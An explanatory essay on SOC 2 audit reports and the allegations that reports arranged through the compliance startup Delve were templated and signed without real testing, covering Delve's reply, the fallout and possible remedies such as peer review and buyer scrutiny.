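System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports date from 2011 and follow standards set by the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants (Journal of Accountancy, *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, 2026). A control is a measure such as requiring a second login step or cancelling an employee's access on their last day. A Type I report covers whether the controls are well designed on a given date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often several months.

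SOC 2 is voluntary, but many large customers won't buy software without a SOC 2 report. The accounting firm Forvis Mazars (2026) says that regulators, investors and company boards also rely on SOC reports. A wrong opinion from an auditor can therefore mislead many people.

A SOC 2 report has four main parts, plus an optional one for other information.

| Part | Who is responsible for it | What software can do |
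|---|---|---|
| **Auditor's report** | Auditor | Fill in names and dates |
| **Management's assertion** that the contents are accurate | Company | Supply a template |
| **Description** of the company's systems and security | Company | Produce a first draft |
| **Controls, tests and results** | Company lists the controls; auditor chooses the tests and writes the results | Collect evidence and check settings |

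An auditor can save a lot of work by using a tool that collects data directly from the company's systems instead of asking for dozens of screenshots. Such a tool might find that 48 of 50 accounts require a second login step. The auditor still has to decide whether the other two matter. One might be an empty test account, or it might be the founder's account, which can open every customer's files. The auditor also has to find out whether the company has more than 50 accounts, because the tool counts only those in the systems it connects to.

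In the Complex Systems podcast episode *Delve into compliance theatre*, host Patrick McKenzie divides the auditor's work into two jobs. The auditor judges whether the controls are sufficient for the company's risks, then tests whether the company follows them. Robodebt needed two similar checks, one on the method and one on each case.

Mondaq's *SOC 2 Isn’t a Software Feature* points out that only a licensed accounting firm independent of the company may issue a SOC 2 report. This rule applies separation of duties between organisations. The company wants a good result and the software vendor wants a satisfied customer, so readers need an opinion from someone who gains nothing from either.

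### What the anonymous customer alleges

Two MIT dropouts, Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar, founded Delve in 2023. They raised $32 million in July 2025 and promised to use AI agents to make companies compliant in days. In December 2025, hundreds of customers received an email warning that a Delve spreadsheet with links to draft audit reports was open to the public. Kaushik confirmed to customers that someone had made the document public by mistake, but called the email's claims about the audits false.

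*Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) then analysed the leaked files. DeepDelver is the pseudonym of someone who worked at one of the affected companies and compared notes with other customers. The leak contained 494 SOC 2 reports. The claim that 493 of them were nearly identical is easy to misread, because the figure counts reports that contain one particular sentence about security software on employees' devices. That sentence comes from each company's description of its own systems, where a shared template could explain it.

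The 259 Type II reports are stronger evidence because the repeated text in them is the auditor's. According to DeepDelver, all 259 listed the same tests and results. In every report, the auditor had been unable to test four controls because the events that would trigger them had not happened. No company had had a security incident, made significant changes to key staff or lost a customer. If each company had a 95% chance of keeping all its customers during the period, the chance that all 259 did so would be less than two in a million.

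DeepDelver also found drafts that already contained the auditor's opinion, tests and results before the customer had described its systems or signed anything. Someone had filled most of one spreadsheet row with the letter "g", apparently as a test, and the auditor's report in the resulting draft had "g" in the blanks. Another draft had one audit firm's name on the cover and a different firm's licence number inside.

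Before signing, an auditor could in principle treat the draft text as a placeholder, carry out the tests and replace whatever turned out to be wrong. The comparison between draft and final reports therefore matters most. DeepDelver compared the draft and final reports of a company called Ziina and found that the only difference was a digital signature from the audit firm Accorp. DeepDelver says the same is true of every other company in the spreadsheet, but names only one more as an example.

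An auditor might test every control and find nothing to correct, so unchanged text doesn't prove that nobody tested the controls. But an auditor who had really examined 259 companies would very probably have found at least one that had lost a customer.

The allegations also cover the evidence. DeepDelver says Delve supplied ready-made minutes for board meetings that never took place and marked security training as complete for employees who had not done any. DeepDelver admits that its own company accepted the minutes and adopted policies it knew were inaccurate. The admission is embarrassing, which makes the account more believable, but the company's conduct also gives DeepDelver a motive to blame Delve.

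### Delve's reply and what followed

Delve states in its *Response to Misleading Claims* that it doesn't issue compliance reports. It collects information, gives auditors access to the evidence and provides a draft for customers to edit. Licensed auditors then test the controls independently and issue the final report. Customers may choose their own auditor or one from Delve's network. Delve attributes the similar wording to standard sets of controls and to templates that auditors provide, and calls the board minutes a starting point that customers are responsible for correcting.

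Delve's reply doesn't settle the main allegation, because the auditors could have signed reports without reviewing them even if Delve never signed any. Standard controls would explain why hundreds of reports list the same measures, but not why the tests of those measures all had the same results. If the auditors wrote the template, its conclusions still came before the evidence. Accorp denies any affiliation with Delve, according to Development Corporate.

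On 3 April, the founders called the disclosures "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower", according to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper. Around the same time, Delve and the startup investor Y Combinator parted ways. According to Observatorio Global UDLAP's summary of TechCrunch's coverage, Delve also removed substandard audit firms from its network and offered customers free repeat audits. Kaushik admitted that Delve "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. These steps suggest that some audits were poor, but Delve has not admitted fabricating anything.

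Several customers, including Lovable and Wispr Flow, announced they were moving to competitors, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Another customer, the maker of the software library LiteLLM, left Delve after attackers published two malicious versions of the library in March. The attack led to a large data breach at Mercor, which hires experts to produce training data for AI. ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026) describes five lawsuits over the breach, one of which names Delve as a defendant because LiteLLM had obtained its SOC 2 report through Delve.

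The claims in that lawsuit are unproven. Mercor was not a Delve customer, and the plaintiffs would presumably have to show that a proper audit of LiteLLM would have made a difference. The attackers got in with stolen publishing credentials, and even a well-audited company can have its credentials stolen. No court appears to have ruled on the allegations against Delve, and no regulator seems to have confirmed taking action.

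### Why the case says little about AI

DeepDelver calls Delve's product "practically devoid" of AI, saying that customers mostly clicked through forms Delve had already filled in and that the chatbot gave generic advice. DeepDelver counted only 14 integrations that actually connected to another system. Delve replies that it supports more than 120 automated integrations and subservices, but reading a setting from another system doesn't require AI.

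It would be a mistake to cite Delve as an example of AI getting compliance wrong. If DeepDelver is right, the problems came from templates and weak auditing, and the case doesn't show how well an AI agent would collect or assess evidence. If Delve is right and the audits were sound, there was no failure to learn from.

One part of DeepDelver's account does involve AI. Delve's AI tool for answering security questionnaires from potential buyers completed about 70% of the questions for DeepDelver's company. It answered that the company managed its laptops centrally and had undergone a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system. Neither was true, but both claims were in Delve's standard policies, which the company had adopted. The tool seems to have correctly repeated what was in those policies.

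### A signer with no reason to refuse

If the allegations are true, auditors signed every report without examining the evidence, and checking it would have been against their financial interest. This differs from approval fatigue, where people try to check but lose concentration, so a warning about careless reviewing would not have helped.

For example, an audit firm might receive 250 clients a year from one software vendor and charge each $1,000. If the firm refuses to sign one report, it risks losing that client's $1,000. If the vendor then sends its clients elsewhere, the firm loses $250,000 a year. The client also wants the report, so nobody involved complains when the auditor signs. Signing could hurt the buyers who read the report later, but they have no part in the audit.

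Low fees add to the problem. DeepDelver claims that a director of one certification firm offered to arrange both a SOC 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate, a similar international credential, for less than $2,000, though DeepDelver did not publish the messages. Half of that would pay for about 11 hours of work at $90 an hour, which is little time to examine several months of a company's security practices.

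### Which remedies would catch it

The AICPA's independence rules address the incentive. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) warns auditors about depending on one vendor for referrals or letting the vendor set the deadline or the audit fee. A vendor's promise of a "clean audit" may also break the rules on advertising. An auditor who can't reduce a serious threat to independence has to decline the work. Plante Moran's *Why a high-quality SOC examination report matters* (2026) suggests that companies choose the auditor before the software to weaken the vendor's influence. But the company still pays its auditor, and an independent auditor can do careless work.

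Repeating a sample of the tests would show whether the controls exist, whatever the auditor's motives. DeepDelver says that more than half of the measures on the company's public security page were never in place. If so, five random checks would have had about a 97% chance of finding at least one missing measure. The tester would need to inspect the laptops or account settings directly, because someone who only reread the evidence in Delve's platform would see the same board minutes and reach the same conclusion. Direct inspection is expensive, and a company might not want a stranger in its systems, so repeat testing is best suited to suppliers that hold very sensitive data.

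In peer review, accountants from outside the firm examine its work. Reviews take place every three years, according to the AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025), so a firm that signs 250 reports a year could sign 750 between reviews. A reviewer who opened only one might see nothing wrong, because one small company could plausibly have lost no customers in three months. The repetition becomes obvious only when someone compares several reports.

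The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) describes AICPA guidance from May under which reviewers may compare about five of a firm's SOC 2 reports if its deadlines look unrealistic or there are other warning signs. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical because the firm didn't adapt them to each client, the audits don't meet professional standards. The firm may then have to change its procedures or pay for an outside review of finished work. The guidance doesn't mention Delve, but such a comparison would probably have exposed the 259 reports quickly if an enrolled firm had signed them and its review had come up in time.

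Comparing the wording of reports may work less well in future. DeepDelver found the pattern partly through copied grammatical mistakes, such as a missing verb in the same sentence of every report. A language model could word each report differently without anyone doing more testing. Reviewers would then learn more from the hours the auditors worked and the evidence they kept, which are harder to disguise by rewriting.

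Buyers can catch some problems sooner. The accounting firm AAFCPAs advises in *SOC Reports* (2026) that a report with no exceptions can be a reason for concern, since most organisations have some. Buyers can also compare what a supplier describes with what the auditor tested. In one leaked report, a listed company's subsidiary claimed that its audit covered five areas, including privacy, but DeepDelver found tests only for security. Even Lovable's report, which came from a different audit firm and had tests specific to the company, described network protections that the auditor had not tested.

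DeepDelver's experience suggests that such questions work when buyers ask them. Many large customers never opened the report. Others asked for the penetration test and the latest risk assessment, and DeepDelver's company lost several deals because it couldn't answer honestly. A buyer with one report can't see that hundreds of others match it, and buyers can't easily compare their reports because SOC 2 reports are confidential. A large company that receives hundreds of reports from its suppliers could compare them using ordinary text-matching software.
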